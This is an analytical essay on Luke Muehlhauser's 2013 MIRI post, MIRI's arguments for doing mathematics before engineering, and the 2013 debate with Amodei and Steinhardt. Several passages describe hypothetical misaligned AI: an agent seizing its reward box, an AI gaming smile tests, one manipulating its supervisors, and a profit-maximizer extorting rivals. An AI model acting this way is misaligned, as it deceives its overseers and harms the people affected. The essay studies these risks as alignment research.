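# Luke Muehlhauser's "From Philosophy to Math to Engineering" and MIRI's case for formal research

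## What the 2013 post says

"From Philosophy to Math to Engineering" is a blog post of about five hundred words on how AI safety research makes progress. Luke Muehlhauser published it on 4 November 2013 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. He was then MIRI's executive director. He compares making such an AI safe to the history of thought about causation. Philosophers argued about causation for centuries before mathematicians defined it exactly and engineers built software on those definitions. The post became a standard explanation of why MIRI put mathematics first, and it has been used to support a stronger claim than Muehlhauser made in it.

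### MIRI's turn to technical research

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For its first four years it consisted of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser recounts in the Friendly AI research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that by 2006 most of its effort went into outreach. MIRI ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning. Muehlhauser took over as executive director in 2011. He wrote in MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015) that he took the job with some reluctance because it meant leaving a research position.

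MIRI's retreat from outreach started as a business decision. In mid-2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, offered to buy the Summit. According to the outreach part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, MIRI provisionally decided to cut back on outreach when those negotiations began. The sale closed in December. MIRI also agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing it with the buyer. In January, MIRI (2013) announced the new name and said it suited "our shifting priorities toward more technical research".

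In April, MIRI (2013) published its plan for the year, which was to do less outreach and more mathematics aimed at "Friendly AI", defined as a stably self-improving AI with humane values. The plan divides the open problems into philosophy problems, which nobody yet knows how to state clearly, and math problems, which a mathematician could start on tomorrow. One of the philosophy problems is how to work out what people would value on better reflection. MIRI hoped that all the philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, as the concept of information did when Claude Shannon formalized it in 1948. The plan thus described the step from philosophy to math seven months before Muehlhauser's post, but not the step from math to engineering.

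MIRI favoured mathematics over philosophy that year for practical reasons. Good philosophical work on Friendly AI was hard to buy, but a clearly stated math problem could interest people who had no view about AI. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

Muehlhauser gave his own reasons on 27 October 2013, eight days before the post, at a meeting about MIRI's strategy that MIRI (2014) later announced on its blog. He and Yudkowsky met with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic. All three visitors had doubts. According to the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser said he had changed his mind at the beginning of 2013 and that his reasons were more spread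 out than Yudkowsky's.

One reason to do technical research was that somebody had to start making progress on it "since no one else will", but Muehlhauser gave more weight to other reasons. He expected certain strategic insights to come only from doing Friendly AI research. For example, he wanted to know how many possible AIs are close to Friendly but would be worse than an AI that simply did not care about people, and how much extra work it would take to get past these near misses. He expected to learn this not "from a philosopher's chair, but from trying to build the systems". He also thought that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and he wanted those people to work on strategy too. He was starting a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, and some participants in MIRI's workshops were joining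 it. He added that academics took technical work more seriously, and that other groups were now doing the strategy research, community-building and rationality training that had occupied MIRI for most of its history.

These reasons mostly concern people and institutions. Earlier in the meeting, Muehlhauser backed Yudkowsky's view that designers must build safety in from the ground up. But when he explained his own change of mind, he did not argue that engineering has to wait until the mathematics is done.

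Under its new focus, MIRI held five workshops in 2013, with 35 researchers. Muehlhauser's impression was that the institute had produced about as much Friendly AI research that year as in all previous years combined. In MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), he wrote that he was more confident in the direction than he had been in April 2013.

### From causality to Friendly AI

Muehlhauser begins *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* with causality. For centuries philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what. Some thought it was impossible, or possible only by experiment. Others developed more precise versions of the ideas involved, such as probability, correlation and the counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise). In the 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others showed that data alone are sometimes enough to identify causes. Engineers used the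 result to write software that infers causes from a data set in seconds.

This kind of inference is called causal discovery. It works by drawing variables as points and causes as arrows between them, then working out which statistical patterns each drawing would produce. For example, flat batteries and empty fuel tanks might be unrelated across all the cars in a city. Among the cars that will not start, however, a flat battery is more likely if the tank is full. In the same way, any two independent causes of one effect are unrelated overall but become related once you hold the effect fixed. A program that finds this pattern in a table of data can infer that the two variables cause the third without anyone running an experiment, provided that the table leaves out no hidden common cause. Data can only sometimes reveal the direction of causation. If A causes B and B causes C, the data show the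 same pattern of dependence as they would if C caused B and B caused A, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two.

Muehlhauser says the same is true of Friendly AI research, where current progress on each sub-problem "lies somewhere on a spectrum from philosophy to math to engineering". At the philosophy end he puts wishes about what a Friendly AI should be like. It should be benevolent, and powerful enough to end suffering and protect people from natural catastrophes. It should allow for moral progress, and not immediately remake the universe to fit the values people happen to hold now, as a cruder design might. It should stay good while it rewrites its own core algorithms. He then describes the parts of the problem that researchers have separated out and started to turn into mathematics.

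Causal analysis has moved all the way from philosophy to math to engineering, since Pearl's mathematics now runs on ordinary computers. Muehlhauser counts it as a piece of the Friendly AI puzzle but does not say which piece.

Solomonoff induction has gone most of the way to mathematics and barely into engineering. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 as an ideal method of prediction. Given a string of data x, the method considers every computer program whose output begins with x, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length. The total weight behind x is

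M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

and the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x). After 01010101, the short program that repeats "01" for ever outweighs the longer ones that do something else next, so the method expects a 0. No computer can carry this out exactly, because nobody can run through every program, and some programs never stop. Engineers had managed workable approximations, Muehlhauser writes, "only for very limited applications".

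Stable self-modification is the problem of getting an AI to keep its goals while it rewrites itself. According to Muehlhauser, two papers had formalized toy versions of parts of this problem. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper is about an agent that has defined its goals in terms of one model of the world and then replaces that model with a better one. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an agent that builds a successor only if it can prove the successor trustworthy. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has trouble approving any successor that reasons as powerfully as it does. The toy versions were meant to give insight through formal analysis, and Muehlhauser does not regard even these small pieces of the problem as solved "to the level of math".

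The last example is superrationality, an idea of the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, because whatever one chooses, the other will choose too. Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this idea using computer programs that play the game and can read each other's code. A program can then cooperate with copies of itself and betray all others, so no opponent can exploit it. Patrick LaVictoire and other participants in MIRI's workshops extended the result to programs that are not copies, each of which looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. Muehlhauser concludes that superrationality "seems to have been, for the most part, successfully transformed into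 math", and that a bit of the engineering has been done as well.

The examples are uneven evidence for MIRI's own way of working. Pearl's work is the only example that reached everyday software, and he was not working on Friendly AI. Solomonoff's mathematics was almost half a century old when the post appeared. MIRI contributed the two toy versions of stable self-modification, which Muehlhauser declines to call solutions, and part of the work on superrationality. The post gives no mathematical example for the question of what a Friendly AI should value. Three months later, Muehlhauser placed a short paper he had written on that question with Chris Williamson "deep in the 'philosophy' end" of the spectrum.

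### The weak step

Muehlhauser uses "seems" deliberately in the verdict on superrationality, and he spends the rest of the post explaining why. He writes that humans are fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out".

He illustrates this with Solomonoff induction, which does not fully solve the problem of induction, the question of what justifies drawing conclusions about the unobserved from the observed. It looks like a universal method, and very sophisticated thinkers have announced that it solves the problem. Muehlhauser says it falls short "for relatively subtle reasons", which he leaves for Yudkowsky to write up later.

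One likely candidate is naturalized induction, MIRI's name for the problem of getting a predictor to treat itself as part of the physical world it predicts. MIRI published on it the following month. Solomonoff's ideal predictor cannot do this, because all of its hypotheses are programs that a computer could run. No computer could run the predictor itself, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it. The mistake was to think that Solomonoff's theorems, which are correct, answered the whole original question, and nobody could have caught it by checking the proofs again.

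This example illustrates the danger well, but one example is weak support for a general claim about what humans are good at. It also counts somewhat against the other half of the claim, that people are skilled at turning mathematics into engineering, because engineers had got so little use out of Solomonoff induction in fifty years.

Muehlhauser then warns that philosophical mistakes of this sort "could be fatal when humanity builds the first self-improving AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's). In a footnote he quotes the philosopher Peter Ludlow's worry that technology will soon leave philosophy behind. He ends by calling philosophical work relevant to Friendly AI "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase he credits to Bostrom without giving a source.

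### The wording and the usual reading

Muehlhauser uses a spectrum from philosophy to mathematics to engineering to describe where work on a problem stands. He never says that the philosophy must be settled before the mathematics begins, or that both must be finished before anything is built. In his account of superrationality, some engineering is under way while the mathematics is only "for the most part" complete.

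Several features of the post suggest the stricter reading. The title moves from philosophy to math to engineering, and the opening story follows the same order, with a "Then" before Pearl and a "Next" before the engineers, who use "this mathematical insight" and so could not have begun without it. "And so it is with Friendly AI research" applies the whole pattern to that field, and "solved to the level of math" suggests successive stages. Finally, if a philosophical mistake could be fatal once a self-improving AI exists, someone needs to find it before then. This last point sets an order only between the philosophy and that particular machine. The claim that designs without a mathematical foundation will fail needs a separate argument, which MIRI made elsewhere.

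Muehlhauser later restated the claim more loosely. In the part of MIRI's *2013 in review* (2014) on strategic research, he writes that Friendly AI research "often involves" sharpening philosophical problems into math problems and then developing those into engineering problems, which allows for research that proceeds differently.

In December 2013 Muehlhauser interviewed the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson on the same theme, and Aaronson introduced the interview to his own readers in *Luke Muehlhauser interviews me about philosophical progress*. In the interview, which MIRI published, Aaronson says that people make progress on the biggest questions by picking off smaller ones that they can attack with "math, empirical observation, or both". This is similar to Muehlhauser's idea of breaking small pieces off a philosophical puzzle, but Aaronson gives observation the same standing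 as math, while Muehlhauser's sequence from philosophy to math to engineering has no separate stage for it.

None of this came up when the post appeared. Muehlhauser filed it among his "short analysis" posts, and it had drawn about 3,500 page views by February 2014, compared with 15,500 for his piece on when AI would arrive. Most of the comments on the copy of *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* on the forum LessWrong are guesses at the identity of three men in a cartoon that illustrated it, who were the philosopher Patrick Suppes, Pearl and the statistician Markus Kalisch. The closest thing to an objection was unintended. When someone guessed that the philosopher was Sewall Wright, another commenter replied that Wright was a biologist who had both formalised and solved the problem of causation for the simple case of linear relationships, so he belonged in the middle of the picture with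 Pearl and also on the right with the engineers. This is a fair point against the tidy version of the history, because Wright did this work in the 1920s, long before the breakthrough in Muehlhauser's story, and came to it from problems in genetics.

Muehlhauser left MIRI in June 2015 for a research job at GiveWell and now leads grantmaking on AI governance and international policy at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), according to Coefficient Giving's page *Luke Muehlhauser*. Web searches turned up no later statement by him revisiting the post, and he does not mention it in his recent comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as lukeprog.

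## MIRI's case for doing the mathematics first

MIRI never believed that mathematics could guarantee that an AI would be safe. Muehlhauser explained why in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* in October 2013, the month before his post on philosophy, math and engineering. He cited cryptography, where people had been breaking "provably secure" systems since the 1970s.

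### Proofs and accumulating errors

In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption scheme only by factoring a large number n, which nobody knows how to do quickly. In the simplest form of the scheme, the sender squares the message, divides by n, and sends the remainder. The receiver, who knows the factors of n, can take the square root.

Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the scheme becomes much easier to break if an attacker can trick the receiver into decrypting a text the attacker chose. If n = 77, for example, the attacker can square 10, divide by 77 to get the remainder 23, and send 23 as if it were an ordinary message. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave the remainder 23, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the receiver might reply with 45. The difference between 45 and 10 is 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, so the attacker has factored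 n. Rabin's theorem was correct, but he had not allowed for this kind of attack.

Other attackers have exploited error messages, or the power a computer uses while it decrypts. A proof about an abstract algorithm covers neither. Rabin also had to assume that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. And some security proofs are wrong. Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme in 2007 with a four-page proof, but the proof contained an error, and Hwang and colleagues broke the scheme two years later.

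Muehlhauser says that Friendly AI has the same problems, since its designers could specify the wrong goal or make a mistake in the proof. He expects the goal to be harder to specify than a cipher's security because it involves so much philosophy. He still says that a Friendly AI proved correct might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." In a footnote he adds that MIRI did not expect to verify a whole AGI, and that perhaps only the top layer of control would need to be simple enough for proofs.

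Support for that "definitely" comes from Yudkowsky's argument about machines that rewrite themselves, not from the cryptography. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, has no proof like Rabin's, but nobody has broken it in practice.

Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to modify itself perhaps a billion times. If each rewrite has an independent chance p of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that the goals survive n rewrites is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 in 1,000, a number invented for illustration, the goals of about 37% of such systems would survive 1,000 rewrites, and those of about 0.005% would survive 10,000. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion rewrites, p would have to be about 1 in 100 billion, and no practical amount of testing could establish a failure rate that low.

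Formal proof avoids this because the steps of a proof do not fail independently. In a 2005 message that MIRI reproduced, Yudkowsky wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. An AI that proved each rewrite safe would take a single risk, that its axioms or its definition of safety were wrong, instead of a separate risk with each of a billion rewrites.

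Yudkowsky also thought that aiming for proof made people better at judging designs. He had heard many informal safety schemes whose inventors gave them perhaps a 40% chance of working, and he was confident that the real chance was zero. In his view, only people who insist on knowing that a design works will examine it closely enough to find the flaws that would make it fail.

The calculation depends on the chance of failure staying the same. If it were 1 in 100 for the first rewrite and fell to a tenth of its previous value each time, the total risk would stay below 2% however many rewrites there were. This could happen if each version of the AI were much better than the last at checking its successor. When critics proposed a statistical alternative, Yudkowsky replied that he could not see where the guarantees would come from, but he accepted that the eventual solution might not use theorems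 about the AI's rewrites. So the argument shows that a machine that rewrites itself without supervision needs some way to stop errors accumulating. Proof is one way, and in 2013 it was the one MIRI knew how to start studying.

### Solutions in principle

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, made a broader case that does not depend on self-modification. Part of it is in MIRI's first research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). Soares and Fallenstein accept that engineers have often built things before anyone had a theory of them, but claim that "certain theoretical insights" have to come first where mistakes can kill people.

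Soares and Fallenstein want designers to understand exactly what problem an AI should solve and why the particular system they have built will solve it. They say the second kind of understanding has to wait for practical systems. So even in MIRI's most ambitious period, its formal agenda put only part of the theory ahead of the engineering.

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares explains how to look for that part. He asks what researchers would "still be unable to solve, even if the challenge were far simpler", for example if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. He then keeps the problems that mathematicians can work on now, that ordinary AI research is unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI.

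Soares uses computer chess as his model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside, was a hoax. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because chess moves, unlike the steps of a calculation, don't follow necessarily from the ones before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching through every possible continuation of the game. No real computer can finish that search, and almost half a century passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Soares argues that somebody who knew only what Poe knew was not ready to start writing a practical chess program.

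He thought AI alignment was still at Poe's stage. Nobody knew how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even with a computer the size of Jupiter connected to robotic factories. The best-known brute-force design for an AI was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff induction from prediction to action. AIXI weighs programs as Solomonoff's method does, and chooses the actions that they predict will earn the most reward. It uses only each program's output and doesn't examine its internal workings.

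This works if the goal is to maximize a score from a box nobody can tamper with. If the AI can reach the box, its best plan is probably to open it and set the score to the maximum. Maximizing diamond is also harder because the amount of diamond doesn't arrive as a score. The machine would have to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms, and work out which were bonded to four others. It would have to keep doing this correctly even after it discovered that atoms are made of smaller particles. Soares says nobody could describe such a program, even for a computer with unlimited power.

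He does not think testing can make up for this. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a repeating signal. One of the resulting circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. If Bird and Layzell had simulated the whole process with only the features they thought relevant, they would never have learned that this could happen. Soares concludes that extensive testing is essential for an AI smarter than people, but that designers also need to understand how the AI searches for solutions and why it will find only acceptable ones.

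The radio shows that a search process can find something its designers had not imagined. But Bird and Layzell discovered it by building real circuits, so it supports realistic experiments at least as much as it supports theory.

The chess argument also doesn't show that people will find a solution for unlimited computing power before they find a practical one, or that the two will be similar. It shows only that any problem people can solve with limited computing power they could also solve with unlimited power, since any program that runs on an ordinary computer would also run on an unlimited one. A critic on LessWrong made a similar point, saying that the best AI systems were entirely different from AIXI, not cut-down versions of it. He imagined engineers asking MIRI for safety features for a dangerous new AI and hearing that MIRI had nothing compatible with a finite machine.

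Soares argues in *MIRI's Approach* that a solution in principle gives designers concepts they need, and that its purpose is "not to run the resulting algorithms". Deep Blue never computed the full tree of chess games, but its designers needed the idea of a tree. Similarly, nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but AI designers routinely use probability theory. For example, they use it to identify what a system can never learn because it initially assigned some possibility zero probability.

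I find no fault with this as a reply to the complaint that nobody can run AIXI.

The chess example does not show whether concepts developed for diamond-making machines will fit neural networks as well as search trees fitted chess. Soares's historical examples, which also include Turing and Church's work on computation and Kolmogorov's on probability, are all successful theories, so they cannot show how often this kind of work succeeds.

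### Zigzags and deconfusion

The critic on LessWrong was arguing with a member of MIRI's staff, who in 2014 had cited Muehlhauser's post to explain why MIRI valued mathematical skill. The staff member's version of the sequence was looser than the original, since work could return to philosophy on its way to engineering. Hutter moved from philosophy to mathematics when he turned his intuitions about intelligence into an equation, and Yudkowsky moved back to philosophy when he objected that the equation missed something, such as an agent's ability to think about itself. The staff member thought this return was a good thing. Writing an intuition down formally was a way to test whether it made sense, but somebody then had to check whether the formal result still answered the original question.

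By 2018 MIRI was describing its aim as "deconfusion", which Soares defines in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he was puzzled that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, and wondered what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides. By twenty he was no longer puzzled, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out. He says that machine learning researchers do not use MIRI's theories and that "they're not supposed to". He valued logical induction, a MIRI theory about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any such theory.

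Soares thought clear concepts mattered for safety because people can build an AGI without them. Evolution is a blind process that produced human intelligence by selecting for reproduction, yet people pursue other goals and use birth control. He feared that an AI trained by trial and error would likewise end up with goals its developers didn't intend.

His main historical example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams, and James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations. This shows how much a formal theory can add, but Maxwell was formalising what Faraday had learned from years of experiments. The example therefore fits a sequence that starts with experiments better than one that starts with philosophy.

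These versions of MIRI's position need very different amounts of mathematics. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguish four arguments for the research. The least demanding, incidental utility, is only the claim that the work will teach researchers something useful about safety, not that it should take priority over anything else.

According to the deconfusion argument, nobody can align advanced AI while still this confused about agency, but this argument does not require a finished theory. The precise specification argument does require a finished theory of rationality, one exact enough for people to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons. The prediction argument requires even more, a theory that would let people predict roughly how any AI will behave, including an opaque neural network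 that somebody else has trained. Rice and Manheim compare the last two to the logician's "there exists" and "for all".

Muehlhauser's 2013 post reads most like an argument for precise specification, because the engineers in his example built their software directly on Pearl's mathematics. The claim that an unproved Friendly AI will fail also needs an exact theory, since without one there would be nothing to prove. Soares's 2018 account needs much less than an exact theory. According to Rice and Manheim, MIRI's researchers have mostly argued for deconfusion, and none of them seem to have made the prediction argument, although some critics have attributed it to them.

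This explains some of the confusion in the debate, but falling back on deconfusion as the goal weakens MIRI's case. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that a theory of rationality can be precise enough to build on, and argues that an imprecise one is too many steps away from a real system to help align it. Others reply that experiments on machine learning systems also reduce confusion, in which case the need for deconfusion is not a reason to do the mathematics first.

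### How MIRI changed course

MIRI's research moved away from pure theory well before MIRI gave up on technical work as its main strategy. In May 2016, MIRI (2016) announced that half its team would spend at least a year studying what to do if methods like those of current machine learning led to AGI. One of the eight problems they would work on was how to get a system to learn a concept without exploiting edge cases. For example, a system that is shown a hundred burritos and asked for more should not make tiny ones because they are cheaper. In its slides for a talk that August, MIRI assumed that AGI might arrive within 20 years. The work was still largely theoretical, but it started from existing kinds of AI.

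MIRI reported in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its senior staff now thought shorter AI timelines more likely, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any great conceptual breakthrough. Shorter timelines favoured research that would produce results sooner and that suited systems like those that existed then. MIRI began exploratory work that it kept private and looked for software engineers.

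In the same update, Soares rated recent progress on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). For 2016 he gave 5 to logical uncertainty and naturalized induction, 2 to specifying values, and 1 to making AI tolerant of its designers' errors. By his ratings, the mathematics had advanced most on reasoning and least on problems close to what goals an AI should have and how people could correct it.

MIRI's 2018 update described the private work in general terms. Staff were writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions quickly. They hoped to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains neural networks. MIRI also continued its work on agent foundations. It decided to keep most new results internal unless it had a specific reason to publish, partly because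 those results might help others build more powerful AI.

The project already departed somewhat from the sequence of philosophy, then math, then engineering, since the programmers were helping to work out the theory. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the fault lay in the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject. MIRI stopped partly because the work was going too slowly for a field with a deadline. Because MIRI had kept the details private, outsiders could not easily judge the project for themselves.

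The failed project was the engineering-heavy one MIRI started in 2017, not the agent foundations programme of 2014. In 2020, MIRI was still pleased with its public theoretical work, including Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses you are considering. Such a framework would help with naturalized induction, where the predictor cannot represent the world that contains it.

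The larger change came three years later, in January 2024, when MIRI (2024) announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and policymakers and the public had turned out to be more receptive to warnings about extinction. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that the institute had grown steadily less hopeful that people would solve the alignment problem in time.

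MIRI gave lack of time as its reason for the change, and did not say that its mathematics had been the wrong kind of work. Its policy goal still puts understanding before building, because MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand AI far better than they do now. Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart added a note saying that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should hire more people for empirical work.

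David Manheim, Rice's co-author, had already argued in 2023 that short timelines did not yet justify giving up on mathematical research. Forecasts of AGI are uncertain, and if regulation slows development, researchers will have more time than forecast. Even if present methods could align the first AGI, he doubted that they would work on AI far more capable than people, so the theory may still be needed later. He also thought that the field had enough money for both mathematical and machine learning research, and that many people suited to the first were less suited to the second. Manheim conceded that the mathematical research was unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, so his case is strongest if MIRI's new policy work succeeds and gives researchers more time.

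In late 2024, in reply to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI's new Technical Governance Team studies how an international halt to AI development could work. In spring 2025, the Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page listed the team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*.

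Mathematical work on self-modification has also continued, in a changed form. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) write in *Understanding Trust* that the original approach, which required an agent to prove that its actions meet some standard, "faced serious obstacles due to Löb's Theorem". Abram Demski, a longtime MIRI researcher, and his co-authors instead study agents that weigh probabilities, and look for conditions under which these agents would choose to keep their own properties over time.

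## The case for working with existing AI methods

Many researchers who shared MIRI's worries about advanced AI wanted to study the problem using existing AI methods. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, argued about this with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky at the October 2013 meeting on MIRI's strategy. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, where Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science. Holden Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad.

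### The October 2013 debate

Muehlhauser compared making an AI safe to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers test some parts of the robot statistically, prove that others have certain properties, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause a fault. He thought a Friendly AI deserved the same treatment and much more effort, since failure would be far worse. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, Steinhardt objected that a Mars rover has an unusually simple environment: "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff." Muehlhauser answered that a superintelligence would therefore need a lot more work. Steinhardt agreed, but said that part of that work was avoiding complete reliance on proving theorems. Muehlhauser pointed out that the rover's engineers didn't rely entirely on proofs either.

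Amodei then said everyone agreed that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a rover. For him, the question was whether designers should react to this complexity "by trying harder to get formal proofs and guarantees" or move away from formal guarantees and think more statistically. He took Yudkowsky to favour the first and Steinhardt the second.

Steinhardt accepted this summary, but Yudkowsky qualified it. He wanted to prove theorems about how the AI reasons, and above all about the part that controls changes to its own code. He did not want to prove theorems about the outside world, which he thought logic described badly. The AI's reasoning itself could be probabilistic.

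Steinhardt also doubted that designers had to build safety in from the ground up. He thought that the more technical safety work researchers do, the later in development they can add the results. Building safety in from the start would take the least technical work, but researchers would then have to persuade many more developers to do things their way. Amodei asked about a vision system that Google might build from neural networks without considering safety. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" to put such a system into a Friendly AI, provided that it only learned about the world and didn't make decisions. But he doubted that anyone could make a complete AI Friendly if it had been built without regard to safety.

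Yudkowsky's main objection to statistical testing was that it only covers conditions like those of the test. If you draw a thousand good balls from a barrel, you can be confident about the next ball from the same barrel. But an AI that becomes far more intelligent gains options it didn't have during testing. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way to make them smile. It passes 10,000 tests, then becomes able to produce smiling faces directly and stops making people happy.

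Steinhardt and Amodei found this AI implausibly stupid. Steinhardt said the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would never become very capable. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example fully understood the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers had misunderstood what it was trying to do. An AI can correct its false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but it gets no such evidence from the world when its goal is wrong.

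Yudkowsky was right that competence does not guarantee good goals, and Steinhardt agreed that specifying goals was "a pretty real problem". But a proof can also fail when conditions change. Attackers broke Rabin's encryption scheme by doing something his theorem had not allowed for. So the example gives good reason to distrust tests, but doesn't show that proofs would be more reliable.

Amodei suggested another way to give an AI the right goals, which was to have it explain its plans step by step and keep asking people whether the steps made sense. Nobody would then have to write down human values in advance. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to manipulate the people supervising it. Steinhardt thought that putting humans in charge of an AI was not yet a concrete plan, because nobody had said how their judgments would change its values.

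Karnofsky accepted that somebody would have to solve the philosophical problems, but he wanted to wait for better tools. He said the right laboratory was one "where you're able to poke your AI", not the current one of pure theory. According to the summary MIRI published, Yudkowsky answered that AI development might go too fast to leave time for this.

Steinhardt and Amodei also disagreed with Yudkowsky about who could turn philosophy into mathematics. They thought MIRI could describe a problem to academics in plain English, since academics are trained to formalize problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before it could hand over the rest.

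### Prosaic alignment and human feedback

In January 2014 Steinhardt had a second conversation with Muehlhauser, which MIRI (2014) published in paraphrase. Steinhardt said he would get other researchers interested in AI safety by pointing to the harm that badly engineered systems do and to society's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, but some people weren't excited about it.

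Steinhardt and Amodei took this approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which they wrote with Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper is about accidents in machine learning, meaning cases where designers had an objective in mind, "perhaps informally specified", but the system they built did something harmful and unexpected. On this definition, researchers can study accidents without first formalizing what the designers wanted. The paper became a standard reference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the original problems with real cases. Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, still writes about the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends his most recent essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

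Christiano had worked on MIRI's kind of mathematics. At the time of the 2013 meeting, he was developing a result about probability and logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop. In November 2016, he argued that alignment researchers should focus mainly on what he called prosaic AGI, an AI that can do what people do but that developers build without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works.

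Christiano claimed only that the chance of prosaic AGI was above 10%, but he thought it deserved more attention than that probability alone would justify. If AGI arrives soon, it is more likely to be prosaic, because there will have been less time for new ideas. Alignment research also matters more in that case, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. He guessed that an hour of work was perhaps ten times as important if AGI was less than 15 years away. Even an AGI that depended on a new idea would probably use many existing techniques.

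Researchers could also start immediately. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends on some unknown detail of the future AI, and the most likely possibility has a one in three chance of being correct. Researchers who assume that possibility have a two in three chance of wasting their work, so knowing the answer in advance would make them at most three times as productive. Christiano thought this potential gain was a poor reason to wait.

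Christiano did not think aligning prosaic AGI would be easy. Its developers would probably use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. This works well when a program can calculate the reward, but nobody could write a program that calculates whether an AI is doing what people want. An AI used to maximize a company's profit might make cheaper products, but it might also manipulate governments or extort the company's rivals. Christiano admitted that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. So he and MIRI both expected to do some theory first, but they disagreed about what kind of AI that theory should address.

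Some people at MIRI thought that nobody could align prosaic AGI. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, since that means ruling out every possible approach, and that nobody had come close. If someone did show that alignment was impossible here, the result would be extremely valuable, because it might persuade AI developers to slow down or build something else. This is a good reply because it justifies working on the problem even for someone who expects to fail, though it doesn't make success any more likely.

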